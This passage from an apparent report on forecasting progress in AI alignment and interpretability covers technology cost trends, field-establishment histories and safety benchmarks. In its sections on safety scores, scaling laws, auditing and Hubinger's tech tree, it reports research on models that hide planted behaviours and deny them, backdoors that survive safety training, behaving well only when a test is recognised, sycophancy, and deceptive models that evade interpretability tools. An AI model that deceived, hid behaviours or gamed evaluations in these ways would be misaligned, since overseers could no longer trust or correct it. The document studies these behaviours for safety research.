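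Among the 53 technologies, the faster ones were also noisier. A straight line fits the relationship closely, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in log cost. K is about 0.06 for a technology that improves by 0.05 a year and 0.40 for one that improves by 0.50 a year. Forecasts for the faster technology miss by about seven times as much, but it improves ten times as fast, so it is slightly easier to forecast relative to its pace. Fast progress in these technologies was therefore not erratic in the way that progress in the invented field B was.

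The method can also forecast rankings. Suppose a rival to solar panels cost a third as much in 2013 and its price never changes. In the middle forecast, solar panels become cheaper than the rival in 2024. Yet even with 33 years of data, the chance that they are cheaper in 2030 is only about 72%.

### Time or effort

Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft, relates cost to cumulative production instead of time, which doesn't by itself make anything cheaper. Cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared Wright's law with extrapolation over time for 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though the paper supplied it with the actual future production, which no real forecaster would know.

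Cumulative production usually grows smoothly, by about the same percentage every year. For solar panels, its logarithm rose by 0.318 a year, and log cost fell by 0.380 for each unit of that rise. Multiplying the two gives a fall in log cost of 0.121 a year, the same as the fall measured directly. When production grows this steadily, a forecaster can predict cost nearly as well from the date as from production. Stephan Alberth's 2008 comparison had found Wright's law vastly superior, but Lafond and colleagues used a different method and more data on errors.

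Of these laws, only Wright's law can be used to predict what would happen if production grew faster, and only if producing more causes costs to fall. Some of the causation may run the other way, because people buy more of a product when its price falls.

Funders of alignment research face a similar problem, with effort in place of production. If effort grows steadily, they can't tell from past results whether progress comes from the extra effort or would have happened anyway, for example because of better computers. The trend could be good enough for a forecast but wouldn't help them decide whether to double the number of researchers.

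### Counting discoveries and papers

Most scientific discoveries don't have a price, so researchers have looked for other things to measure. *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (Arbesman, 2009) uses the size of newly discovered things to measure how easy they were to find. The average diameter of newly found minor planets fell by about 2.5% a year, halving every 28 years. The average weight of newly described mammal species fell at almost the same rate. For chemical elements, the paper uses the inverse of atomic weight, because heavy elements tend to be rare and unstable. This inverse fell by about 0.7% a year.

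An exponential curve accounts for 93% of the variation in the data for minor planets, but only about a third for mammals and elements. Arbesman also accepts that newly discovered mammals may be getting smaller simply because most mammals are small.

The rate of discovery did not fall as fast as discoveries became harder. Zoologists continued to describe about 250 mammal species per decade, and the number of known minor planets grew almost exponentially. Arbesman explains this by treating the rate of discovery as scientific output multiplied by ease. He reports that this gives a roughly S-shaped curve for total discoveries, but that shape depends on his assumption that output also follows an S-shaped curve. If output were constant, discoveries would slow from the start and the total would flatten. If output grew exponentially, and faster than ease declined, the total would never flatten. A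 forecaster who knows how quickly discoveries are getting harder therefore still needs a forecast of scientific output.

Papers are easier to count than discoveries, and some models predict which topics will attract more papers. *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* describes such work at Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which sorts scientific papers into clusters. A cluster has "extreme growth" if its share of all papers grows by 8% a year from its peak year. ETO's first model had four parameters and predicted growth three years ahead, but only about 10% of the clusters it flagged grew that fast. Just under 9% of all clusters in ETO's data have extreme growth, so picking clusters at random might have done almost as well.

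ETO has since switched to a neural network with 141 inputs, such as a cluster's age and number of international collaborations, and reports large gains. It tested the network on clusters held back from training, but these came from the same years as the training data. This is a weaker test than hindcasting, because forecasters have to predict years later than any in their data.

Even a perfect model of this kind would predict attention rather than understanding. In a field divided like optics before Newton, the number of papers could grow because every school has to answer the others. In *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched 34 million papers for those that connect ideas in a way that exposes a gap for others to fill. One example is Leonard Adleman's 1994 demonstration that DNA molecules can solve a mathematical routing problem,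 which linked two topics that earlier papers had connected only indirectly.

Only 0.84% of papers open a gap of this kind, and the share has fallen since about 1930. These papers receive fewer citations in their first five years than other papers that combine ideas in new ways, but more over twenty years. A count of papers gives them no extra weight, and an early count of citations underrates them. Kedrick and colleagues also measure influence by citations, so their results don't directly show how much anyone's understanding improved.

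### Safety scores that measure capability

Extrapolating a trend in alignment research requires a measure that improves because of that research, but many safety scores also improve whenever models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, showed how common this was. They combined the results of 12 ordinary tests, on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then measured the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test, where 1 would mean an identical order.

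The correlation with model capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could have raised both scores simply by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on tests of conduct. The correlation was −0.67 for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventures.

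The choice of scoring rule could matter as much as the choice of test. Ren and colleagues measured how well language models' confidence in their answers matches their accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of this, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another score, based only on the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20.

Later work that measures what models do has mostly found a weaker link between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and models' ratings in a public contest. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points but lowered the harm score, where higher is safer, by 0.09. Tests of robots' plans suggest how gains in capability can be mistaken for gains in safety. *Using large language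 models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) found that a model's safety rate is very nearly the share of its plans that a robot could carry out, multiplied by a measure of how safely it constructs them. If the share of workable plans rises from 40% to 80% while the measure of safe construction stays at 50%, the safety rate doubles from 20% to 40%, although the model is no more careful. Among 18 open models, the measure of safe construction improved with size only about a sixth as fast as the ability to make workable plans.

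Correlations like these can weaken sharply when more models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran four safety tests for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools, on up to 22 models. The correlation between scores on two of the tests was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18. In one test, models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's headline measure, higher than five of 21 models. On this test, the correlation between recognising harmless records and general knowledge was 0.85 among the first nine models and 0.16 among 20. Wang and colleagues planned later stages after seeing earlier results and call the analysis exploratory, but seven or nine models are too few to rely on.

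All of these correlations compare different models, mostly at about the same time. A forecaster needs to know how a score changes from year to year, which requires repeating the same test.

### A scaling law for alignment

Some researchers have tried to find trends over model size instead of time. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how much effort it takes to reduce a particular risk to a fixed level. If the effort grows as N^α, where N is model size, an α below 1 means effort grows more slowly than model size. Canale found no earlier paper that had measured this relationship directly.

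His estimates differ widely by risk. The computing power needed to protect text classifiers against attacks grew as N^0.60, so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much. α was about −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated attitudes. For sycophancy it was 0.89, but that estimate was too uncertain to show whether α is above or below 1. A planted backdoor, which makes a model behave badly when it sees a hidden trigger, was easy to remove if the trainers knew the trigger. Otherwise, it survived safety training at four of the five model sizes.

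Extending these lines to much larger models may be misleading, because different parts of the burden may grow at different rates. Suppose that one part grows as 100 × N^0.5 and another as N^1.5. At N = 1, the total grows roughly as N^0.51, because the second part is only about 1% of it. At N = 100, the parts are equal and the total grows as N^1. At N = 10,000, it grows as N^1.49. Anyone who fitted a line to the small models would badly underestimate the effort needed for the large ones. In Canale's data, the slopes for false answers and risky attitudes rise towards 1 among the larger models.

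In this single-author preprint, Canale uses one training method per risk and models of up to 72 billion parameters, and makes no claim about the most advanced systems. A better training method could change α, so the exponents apply to today's methods and don't measure how fast researchers improve them.

### The series that exist so far

The most direct measure over time is how often models misbehave in a fixed set of situations. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, about the split expected by chance. But it rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, more than sampling error can easily explain.

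Each of these series has only two points. A forecaster can draw a line through them but can't say how far to trust it, because one change isn't enough to estimate K.

The trend with model size can also reverse between generations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored sycophancy in Google's Gemini models (lower is better). In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored worse than the smaller Flash model, 1.94 to 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro scored slightly better, 1.46 to 1.53. Both lines improved, but someone who had seen only the earlier generation would have expected larger models to be more sycophantic. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) also found uneven changes between versions, and attributes them largely to how developers combine safety training with training for special purposes. A model's rate of misbehaviour therefore depends on its developer's choices as well as on what researchers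 know how to do.

Extrapolating a trend also depends on whether the test still works. Models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a falling rate of bad behaviour could mean that they behave well only when they recognise a test. Tests also change. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that several of the most cited tests of AI agents needed substantial correction after independent checks. Scores from before and after a correction can't be compared unless someone retests the older models.

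Auditing exercises avoid some of these problems because the organisers plant the flaws and know the right answers. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny them. An AI agent questioned each model, with or without extra tools, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

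This is also a test of interpretability, because some of the tools let the investigator look inside the model. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It had another AI system write many varied texts for the model to continue. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into components meant to represent single concepts, helped little. Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

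These numbers depend heavily on how the organisers planted the flaws. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools revealed useful evidence on their own that the investigator then failed to use. A more capable investigator could therefore raise the scores even if the interpretability tools had not improved.

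Interpretability researchers have used their judgement to make forecasts with specific dates, and an annual audit would provide a trend to compare with those forecasts. The organisers would need to keep the same 56 models and the same investigator so that only the tools changed, but the models would be years out of date by the end. The forecaster would also have to extrapolate something like the logarithm of the failure rate, because a success rate can't rise above 100%.

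If the first result is from 2026 and another follows each year, the fifth arrives in 2030. Five results give four yearly changes, the fewest for which Farmer and Lafond's formula has a finite answer. For a forecast four years ahead, to 2034, the expected squared error would be 3 × (4 + 16/4), or 24, times the square of the estimated yearly noise. Even without correlated shocks, the forecast would typically miss by about five times the size of an ordinary year's shock.

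## How long earlier fields took to establish themselves

If a field's own record is too short to extrapolate, a forecaster can look at how long other fields took to reach the same point. Snodin and Kinniment found no earlier study of the way large fields that aim to build a technology become self-sustaining, so they collected the histories of ten such fields.

### Ten fields and 29 factors

They looked for fields with a clear technological goal, in which academic research played a large part. They preferred recent fields and large ones, partly because data on large fields are easier to find. They chose ten fields, including AI, fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines and solid-state batteries. The others are DNA nanotechnology (building tiny structures from DNA), genetic circuits (genes engineered to control one another), clean meat (meat grown from cells), atomically precise manufacturing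 (assembling products atom by atom) and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS, a programme for repairing the damage of ageing).

For each field, one of the two usually spent 10 to 20 hours reading Wikipedia, searching the web and skimming papers, then marked 29 factors as on or off for every year, in most cases from 1920 to 2020. "Risk-tolerant funding" is on when the field receives more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from funders who accept that the work may fail. "Early prototypes exist" is on once someone has built a device with at least some of the intended function, so a fusion reactor counts even if it produces far too few reactions to generate power. "No scientific pushback" is on if researchers noted no opposition from prestigious critics or the scientific establishment.

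The time a field took to establish itself runs from its "origin year", when someone first deliberately worked on the technology, to the year it passed Snodin's test for being self-sustaining. Snodin and Kinniment tried to turn this test into a rule based on the number of papers, but found none they were happy with, so they relied on judgement. In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, they explain their choice of year for the eight fields that passed.

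| Field | Year | Main reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted that they had fusion programmes |
| AI | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop united scattered researchers |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers built the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers in one issue of *Nature* showed the first designed circuits |
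| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | The US started a national nanotechnology programme |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found a way to avoid extreme inflammation |
| Clean meat | 2013 | A prototype burger had a public tasting |

Eight earlier fields took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years to establish themselves, with a median of 18. Genetic circuits were the fastest and clean meat the slowest. Two others, atomically precise manufacturing and SENS, had not established themselves when Snodin wrote, though one had been going for 31 years and the other for 40.

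Leaving out the two fields that were not yet established would make establishment look quicker than it is. Snodin therefore also used the Kaplan–Meier method, which keeps unfinished cases in the sample. AI Impacts used the same method for mathematical conjectures. Snodin's estimate with this method is a mean of 31 years, with a 10% chance of establishment by year 5 and a 90% chance by year 63.

The upper end of that range depends on a single field, clean meat. The estimated chance stays at 70% from year 26 until year 63, when clean meat brings it to 100%, and this gap contributes about 11 of the 31 years in the mean. Clean meat's 63 years depend on the starting date chosen. Snodin told a reader that they had counted from the 1950s because Willem van Eelen was already working on the idea then. Counting from NASA's work in the 1970s would give about 40 years, and counting from a widely reported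 2005 plan for large-scale production would give 8.

Some fields also establish themselves long before they succeed. By this test, fusion research has been a self-sustaining field since 1955, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station.

### What came before establishment

In all eight established fields, early prototypes first appeared between the origin year and establishment. Risk-tolerant funding, practical designs and a network of researchers in regular contact also first appeared in this period in seven fields. In six, the same was true of a high-profile paper, practical work, a belief that the technology would matter, and powerful people who wanted it. In five of the eight, advances in fabrication came earlier, about 10 to 25 years before establishment.

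With 29 factors, some patterns will appear by chance. On average, a factor had about a 44% chance of first switching on during this period. The chance that a particular factor would do so in all eight fields is 0.44⁸, or about 0.14%, and the chance that at least one of the 29 would is about 4%. So the result for prototypes is probably not a coincidence. The results for funding and networks are less informative, because a field could hardly sustain itself without some money and a few researchers who know one another.

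Fields often became established without things that sound important, such as a prestigious advocate, international competition, public awareness, commercial products or an idea that easily captures the imagination. Government interest was not necessary either. Snodin points out that these factors may still help, and may be rare only because they are hard to achieve.

The total number of factors present was a better predictor than most individual factors. Snodin thinks a field with fewer than 13 is unlikely to become self-sustaining the next year, while one with more than 20 is quite likely to, unless it has been stuck at a high count for years. But this rule is based on only eight establishment years, and nobody has tested it on other fields.

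Atomically precise manufacturing and SENS had not become established fields despite a decade or more of risk-tolerant funding. Both lacked prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists, whereas none of the eight established fields had either problem in the year it was established. Snodin treats this as weak evidence, because he and Kinniment probably heard of these two fields through futurist and effective altruist circles, which may favour very ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists reject. Fields that failed without attracting much attention are also hard to find.

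Snodin also concedes that the same person recorded a field's factors and chose its establishment year. When several years looked plausible, that person may have favoured one in which many factors switched on, which would make the factors look more predictive than they are. A possible sign of this is that the link between the factor count and establishment is suspiciously stronger in the establishment year than in the years on either side. The stronger link could also be real, since a single event can transform a field's prospects. The overall relationship held when Snodin dropped three fields at random or shifted the establishment years by a few years.

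Quantum computing shows how much the findings depend on the judgment of whoever codes the data. In 1996, the year the field became established, the physicists Serge Haroche (who later won a Nobel Prize) and Jean-Michel Raimond attacked the idea in print, calling it "the experimenter's nightmare". Yet Snodin and Kinniment recorded no scientific pushback against the field that year. If they had counted this criticism, the absence of pushback would no longer separate all the successes from the failures.

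*New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces the origins of more than 350 fields to the methods and instruments that made them possible. This evidence supports the importance of tools in a much larger sample than Snodin and Kinniment's ten fields, and it fits the early advances in fabrication. Snodin and Kinniment found that only in quantum computing did a theoretical result dramatically change how people saw the technology.

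Statistical forecasts of field growth don't reach far enough ahead to replace these rough base rates. Kinniment reports in *Self-sustaining fields literature review* that researchers could predict moderately well which topics would grow quickly over the next three years, but struggled to predict growth more than five years ahead. One of the better methods scored about 0.25 on an index that divides correct predictions of fast growth by all such predictions plus the fast-growing topics the method missed. If it predicted fast growth for as many topics as actually grew fast, about 40% of those predictions were right. Such methods also need published papers, so they are of little use for a field that has fewer than about 20.

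### Quantum computing before and after Shor

In the early 1980s, Yuri Manin and Richard Feynman realised that ordinary computers would need enormous amounts of time to simulate most quantum systems. Feynman suggested building a computer that used quantum effects. In *Introduction to Quantum Algorithms*, Shor recounts that David Deutsch gave an abstract model of such a machine in 1985 and asked whether it could help with ordinary problems. For the next nine years, the best examples people found were problems contrived to suit a quantum computer.

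Shor was getting nowhere until he saw Dan Simon's paper on one of these contrived problems, which a quantum computer could solve far faster than any known classical method. As he recalls in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022), he then turned to discrete logarithms, which involve recovering an exponent from a remainder. For example, if a power of 3 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, the exponent could be 3, since 3³ = 27 = 3 × 7 + 6. His first quantum algorithm covered only cases that ordinary computers could already handle, but it worked so differently from the classical method that he kept going. He solved the general problem in April 1994 and factoring later the same week.

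A number can be factored by finding the length of a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 2 to half that length gives 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a number hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find the length of the pattern, but a quantum computer could find it quickly. Many codes are safe only while factoring is slow, so governments suddenly had a reason to care about quantum computers.

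According to *A Re-evaluation of Shor's Algorithm*, one group of researchers wrote that an efficient quantum factoring algorithm would be a good way to attract money for building a quantum computer. Shor found one within hours of their sending the final version to the editors. A year earlier, Gilles Brassard had joked at a gathering in Montréal about using quantum computers to factor numbers, and *My Struggles with the Block Universe* (2014) recounts that one colleague thought the news of Shor's algorithm was another of Brassard's jokes. These researchers had identified the field's bottleneck, as a forecaster might in McNerney's model, but this didn't let them predict when someone would get past it.

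The main objection to quantum computing was that quantum states are fragile. Ordinary computers can protect data by storing extra copies, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. *An Overview of Quantum Computing for Technology Managers* (2008) notes that, for this reason, it looked unlikely that anyone would ever find a way to correct errors. Shor then found one. *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021) reports that within two and a half years of his algorithm, theorists had proved that a long quantum computation can be reliable if the hardware's error rate is below a certain threshold. The sceptics had underestimated how well theorists could solve the problem of errors, though they were right that the machines would be very hard to build.

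A forecaster in 1993 looking only at the field's past output would have expected more contrived problems. The field grew rapidly after 1994 because of one theoretical result and the security agencies' reaction to it. Kinniment's review suggests that this combination is common. One study found that discoveries and outside events played a part in about 60% of new topics, and that government action was the most frequent outside event.

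### Alchemy and genetics

Chemistry had to replace its basic categories before it could mature. In the early 1600s, Jan Baptist van Helmont planted a 5-pound willow in 200 pounds of soil and watered it for five years. The tree then weighed about 169 pounds, and the dried soil had lost only two ounces. According to Slime Mold Time Mold, he rightly concluded that the wood had not come from the soil, but decided that water had turned into wood. He didn't consider that much of the weight might have come from the air, although he worked on gases and coined the word "gas".

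His mistake came from working with the wrong list of substances, on which water was the only candidate left. His measurements were good enough, so more careful weighing would not have corrected it. The bloggers, who judge a science's maturity by its entities and rules, stress that the list of entities should be short. Chemists eventually accounted for all naturally occurring matter on Earth with 94 elements. A chemist with a fixed list must explain a new observation with the elements already on it, and cannot add another "principle" as an alchemist always could.

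The argument is more convincing as a description of mature chemistry than as a way to predict when a field will mature. Antoine Lavoisier's 1789 list of elements, published more than a century after van Helmont's death, still included light and heat. Chemists made enormous progress with this partly wrong list, and learned which entries were wrong only through further work. Alchemists had found rich patrons for centuries, so a field can attract money for a long time without the right concepts.

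In genetics, by contrast, Gregor Mendel found good rules long before anyone knew what genes were made of. He crossed purple-flowered peas with white-flowered ones, and all the offspring had purple flowers. When he let these plants fertilise themselves, white flowers returned in about a quarter of the next generation (224 of 929 plants). He explained this by supposing that each plant carries two copies of a hereditary factor and passes on one at random. If P stands for purple and p for white, a Pp plant that fertilises itself produces PP, Pp, pP and pp offspring equally often. Only the pp plants, one in four, have white flowers.

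Mendel published his work on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored it until 1900. Within about 15 years of its rediscovery, geneticists were using crosses between fruit flies to work out the order of genes along chromosomes. They didn't yet know that genes were made of DNA, whose structure remained unknown until 1953. So researchers can define something by its effects and use it to predict a good deal decades before they learn what it physically is.

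Knowing what genes are made of became important later. Slime Mold Time Mold give the example of cancer, which doctors long classified by the organ where it started. Sorting tumours by their mutations often predicts better how they will respond to treatment, and nobody could sort tumours this way using Mendel's rules alone.

The two histories also show that a major result doesn't reliably create a field. Shor's algorithm drew in governments within two years, but Mendel's paper was largely overlooked for 34. Shor published for a community that was already looking for a use for quantum computers, and his result threatened something governments wanted to protect, while Mendel had neither advantage.

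### The claim of 30 to 40 years

In a forum discussion of alignment, one researcher argued that progress depends on leading researchers, whose efforts don't "stack" because each new one tends to start in a new direction. On this view, doubling their number would come nowhere near halving the time to a solution. As a crude illustration, if every approach took 30 years of work to succeed, starting more approaches would not make the first success come sooner.

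A commenter agreed and estimated how long demanding new fields take to become normal science, in Kuhn's sense. In the commenter's account, young researchers find the founders' ideas so attractive that they spend their early careers adding details to them. Serious criticism then takes another 20 to 30 years, and a field usually needs at least 30 to 40 years to mature. The commenter thought alignment was then 10 to 15 years old and had at least another 25 to 35 years to go, and knew of no group that had ever shortened the process. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since 30 to 40 years minus 10 to 15 leaves 15 to 30.

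The commenter relied on general experience of how new academic fields develop and didn't list any fields in support. Snodin and Kinniment's data can't show whether the commenter is right, because a field can attract money and people long before its researchers agree on a framework. AI became self-sustaining in 1956 by their test, but its researchers were still arguing half a century later over whether to build systems from explicit rules or train neural networks. Genetics was faster if counted from 1900, with researchers solving puzzles within a shared framework about 15 years later. Counting from Mendel's own paper makes that about 50 years, so the start date matters here as much as it does for clean meat.

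Another reader mentioned quantum physics, where many senior physicists have given up on questions of interpretation while younger ones take them seriously again. This fits the idea that attitudes change with generations. But the field is about a century old, and physicists have used it to make extremely accurate predictions for most of that time, so researchers can do normal science while disagreeing about foundations.

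As one reply pointed out, the conclusion about stacking also depends on every approach taking equally long. If each approach instead takes between 10 and 50 years to succeed, with every duration equally likely, then on average a single approach takes 30 years, but the fastest of nine independent ones takes only 14. Researchers who refuse to follow one another are then useful, because nobody knows in advance which approach is quick. The gain shrinks if some approaches can't succeed, or if the successful one needs lessons from earlier failures.

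People can measure whether researchers are coming together. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) examined networks of co-authors and found that every field in its sample went through a similar change, in which small separate groups merged until a chain of joint papers connected nearly all active authors. The fields grew at different speeds, so the pattern doesn't support a standard waiting time of 30 years or any other length. Co-authors can disagree about fundamentals, so a connected network is only an indirect sign of a shared framework.

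### Famous misjudgements of timing

According to a speech he gave in France in 1908, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in 1903. People who worry about AI often tell this story to show that a breakthrough can seem decades away to the people who are about to make it.

Fusion researchers, by contrast, were too optimistic. Snodin and Kinniment report that people expected fusion to develop as quickly as nuclear fission, which had gone from discovery to a bomb in under seven years. In 1951, a false report of controlled fusion convinced several countries that a race had begun. They increased their spending, then found that the problem was very difficult.

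Both stories show that experts can be badly wrong, but not how often they are. People repeat Wright's remark because it was so wrong. Nobody quotes a person who correctly said in 1901 that some machine was fifty years away. Forecasts about technologies that never arrived are even easier to forget, because no anniversary prompts anyone to look them up.

The stories also can't be used to estimate how often experts are wrong when they say a technology is decades away. Suppose experts say this about 1,000 technologies, and 20 of them arrive within five years, along with 5 others that experts did expect by then. Experts then failed to foresee 80% of the technologies that arrived, but only 2% of their "decades away" forecasts were wrong in this way. A collection of anecdotes reflects the 80%. A forecaster needs the 2%, and can estimate it only from a list of forecasts that somebody compiled before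 knowing how they turned out.

### Placing interpretability and alignment

Snodin and Kinniment did not score interpretability or alignment research, so the placement below is this report's rough application of some of their factors.

| Factor | Interpretability | Alignment research as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-tolerant funding | On | On |
| Network of researchers | On | On |
| High-profile paper | On | On |
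| Early prototypes | On | Disputed |
| Sense that progress is possible | Mostly on | Divided |
| No scientific pushback | Off | Off |

Both fields easily pass the thresholds for money and people, which are only about $2 million in 2021 dollars and a network of about five people. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay about how few people work on the problem, mentions an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers, who would cost $15 million a year at only $50,000 each.

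Interpretability has prototypes in the study's sense, since its tools can already reveal some of what a network represents. Whether alignment has prototypes depends on the goal. Training methods that make today's models more honest are prototypes if the same approach will work on much more capable systems. People who expect the approach to fail on those systems would say the field has no prototype, which would put alignment in the same position as atomically precise manufacturing and SENS.

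The same disagreement affects the field's identity, which is part of the test for being self-sustaining. One critic of the post *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* objected that it counted theorists working on a speculative form of interpretability but left out people building on current interpretability methods. The critic also wanted to count people who make commercial models more honest. A field whose researchers can't agree on who belongs to it doesn't yet have the "clear identity" that Snodin describes. Interpretability researchers agree more about what they study, though not about whether they have a paradigm.

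Interpretability and alignment both face pushback by the study's definition, because opposition from a few prestigious critics is enough to rule out "no scientific pushback". Sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully explain large networks, and some well-known AI researchers dismiss the dangers that alignment is meant to prevent. Snodin and Kinniment might have judged the two fields more leniently, given how they treated Haroche and Raimond.

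Judged only by their money and people, both fields look established or close to it. The main doubt is whether they could survive losing a few backers, because much of the work is done at a handful of AI companies or depends on a few large donors. A reader of the ten-field study suggested that companies may also fund a field generously to influence its results, for example to avoid regulation. Such a field would count as self-sustaining, but its research could be worth less than that of a smaller field whose few funders wanted the right answer.

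## What was forecast for interpretability and what happened

In 2013, when neural networks were starting to recognise objects in photographs, hardly anyone expected to understand them. Olah recalled years later that many people thought it was impossible to really understand them, and that nobody foresaw as much progress as followed.

By about 2020, Olah and his colleagues could explain how some of the neurons in small vision networks worked together. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) gives the example of a car detector that responds when wheel detectors are active below the body of a car, and combines this with other visual signals. So the sceptics of 2013 were too pessimistic, at least about parts of small networks. But Olah described their opinions from memory rather than quoting recorded forecasts, and people remember wrong predictions best.

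Progress was uneven even for him. He spent roughly his first three years on mostly unproductive approaches, such as drawing pictures of very small networks. DeepDream then appeared, a program that exaggerates whatever a network detects in a picture until people can see it. He needed about two more years to work out how to use it as a scientific tool.

Sceptics then objected that these methods would fail on language models, very large models or models that plan. They were partly right. When Olah, Amodei and their colleagues at Anthropic began studying language models in 2021, they could interpret a few neurons straight away, but the great majority responded to a mixture of unrelated words and concepts.

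Someone who knew neuroscience could have predicted this difficulty. Like the jump in the invented field B, it mainly surprised people who lacked information that others already had. According to Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, researchers first reported such mixed neurons in artificial networks in 2016, but neuroscientists had been describing them in brains since perhaps 1998. In 1996, neuroscientists had also published the basic method that interpretability researchers later used to separate the mixtures.

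### Hubinger's tech tree

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is named after the charts in strategy games that show which inventions a player needs before getting others. It arranges eight interpretability problems by how hard he expected them to be and which depend on which, but gives no dates for solving them.

Much of the tree depends on the difference between explaining a chosen part of a model and establishing something about the whole model. A researcher may know exactly what one part does and still be unable to rule out that another part produces plans to deceive people.

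Hubinger also asked whether a tool keeps working once developers train on its output. If they reward a model whenever the tool finds no sign of deception, the model may stop deceiving, or it may keep deceiving in ways the tool misses. The hardest cases involve what he calls deceptive models, which understand enough about their own training to pretend to comply with it.

| | Problem | Hubinger's comment in 2022 | State in late 2026 |
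|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain most of the main parts of a trained model | The most tractable | Partly solved |
| 2 | Explain why training produced those parts | Some recent progress | Solved in a few cases |
| 3 | Build tools for studying parts that stay accurate when developers train on their output | Almost no progress | Unsolved |
| 4 | Check whether a non-deceptive model has some property anywhere in it | Very few results | Some success in staged tests |
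| 5 | Explain why training produced such properties | Would be extremely impressive | Unsolved |
| 6 | Reliably train a non-deceptive model to have or lack such properties | Would put alignment within reach | Unsolved |
| 7 | Detect deception in a model that tries to hide it | Extremely difficult | Unsolved |
| 8 | Train the deception away | The "holy grail" | Unsolved |

The judgements in the last column are fairly safe because Hubinger's definitions are demanding. Solving even the first problem would require a robust understanding of most of the main parts of most models. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more, which would mean Anthropic had found about 3% at most. Researchers had also traced only a small number of the connections between concepts, and he expects there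 to be millions. If the later problems depend on this one, none of them can have been fully solved either.

Researchers have had more success explaining how parts of a model arise. Hubinger's example is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" comes up again, the induction head helps the model predict "B". Researchers found that induction heads emerge during a distinct phase of training in essentially all language models of the usual design.

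Progress has broadly followed the order Hubinger laid out, with one partial exception. He guessed that the easiest way to check a whole model would be to first develop tools that keep working even when a model is trained on their output. Researchers have instead gone straight to staged audits like those in AuditBench. In one audit that Amodei describes, several teams found a flaw that another team had planted, some using interpretability tools. This counts only slightly against Hubinger, who had recommended such exercises and thought people could make progress on them directly. Finding one planted flaw is also much easier than checking a model for any property someone might care about.

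His view of the main obstacle has held up less well. He thought explaining most parts of a model was largely a matter of scale, and that having more researchers apply existing techniques could be enough for individual important models. In 2025, Sharkey listed several conceptual problems that adding researchers would not obviously solve, including the lack of a satisfactory definition of the units researchers were looking for.

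One reader pointed out that the tree ignores changes in the models. Researchers who studied only small image classifiers might solve the sixth problem quickly, but their solution might not help with language models. Another reader doubted that understanding training would do much to make tools survive it. If that reader is right, the tree loses one of its main dependencies.

### How sparse autoencoders work

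Most neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction, for example

dog = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), bridge = (−0.5, −0.87),

where the numbers are the activity of the two neurons. The first neuron changes for all three concepts, so anyone who studies it alone will see a muddle. The pair of neurons is perfectly clear as long as only one concept is present. But if all three are present at once, their values add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. This kind of packing therefore works only if few concepts are active at the same time.

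A sparse autoencoder uses that fact to recover the directions. Researchers build one as follows:

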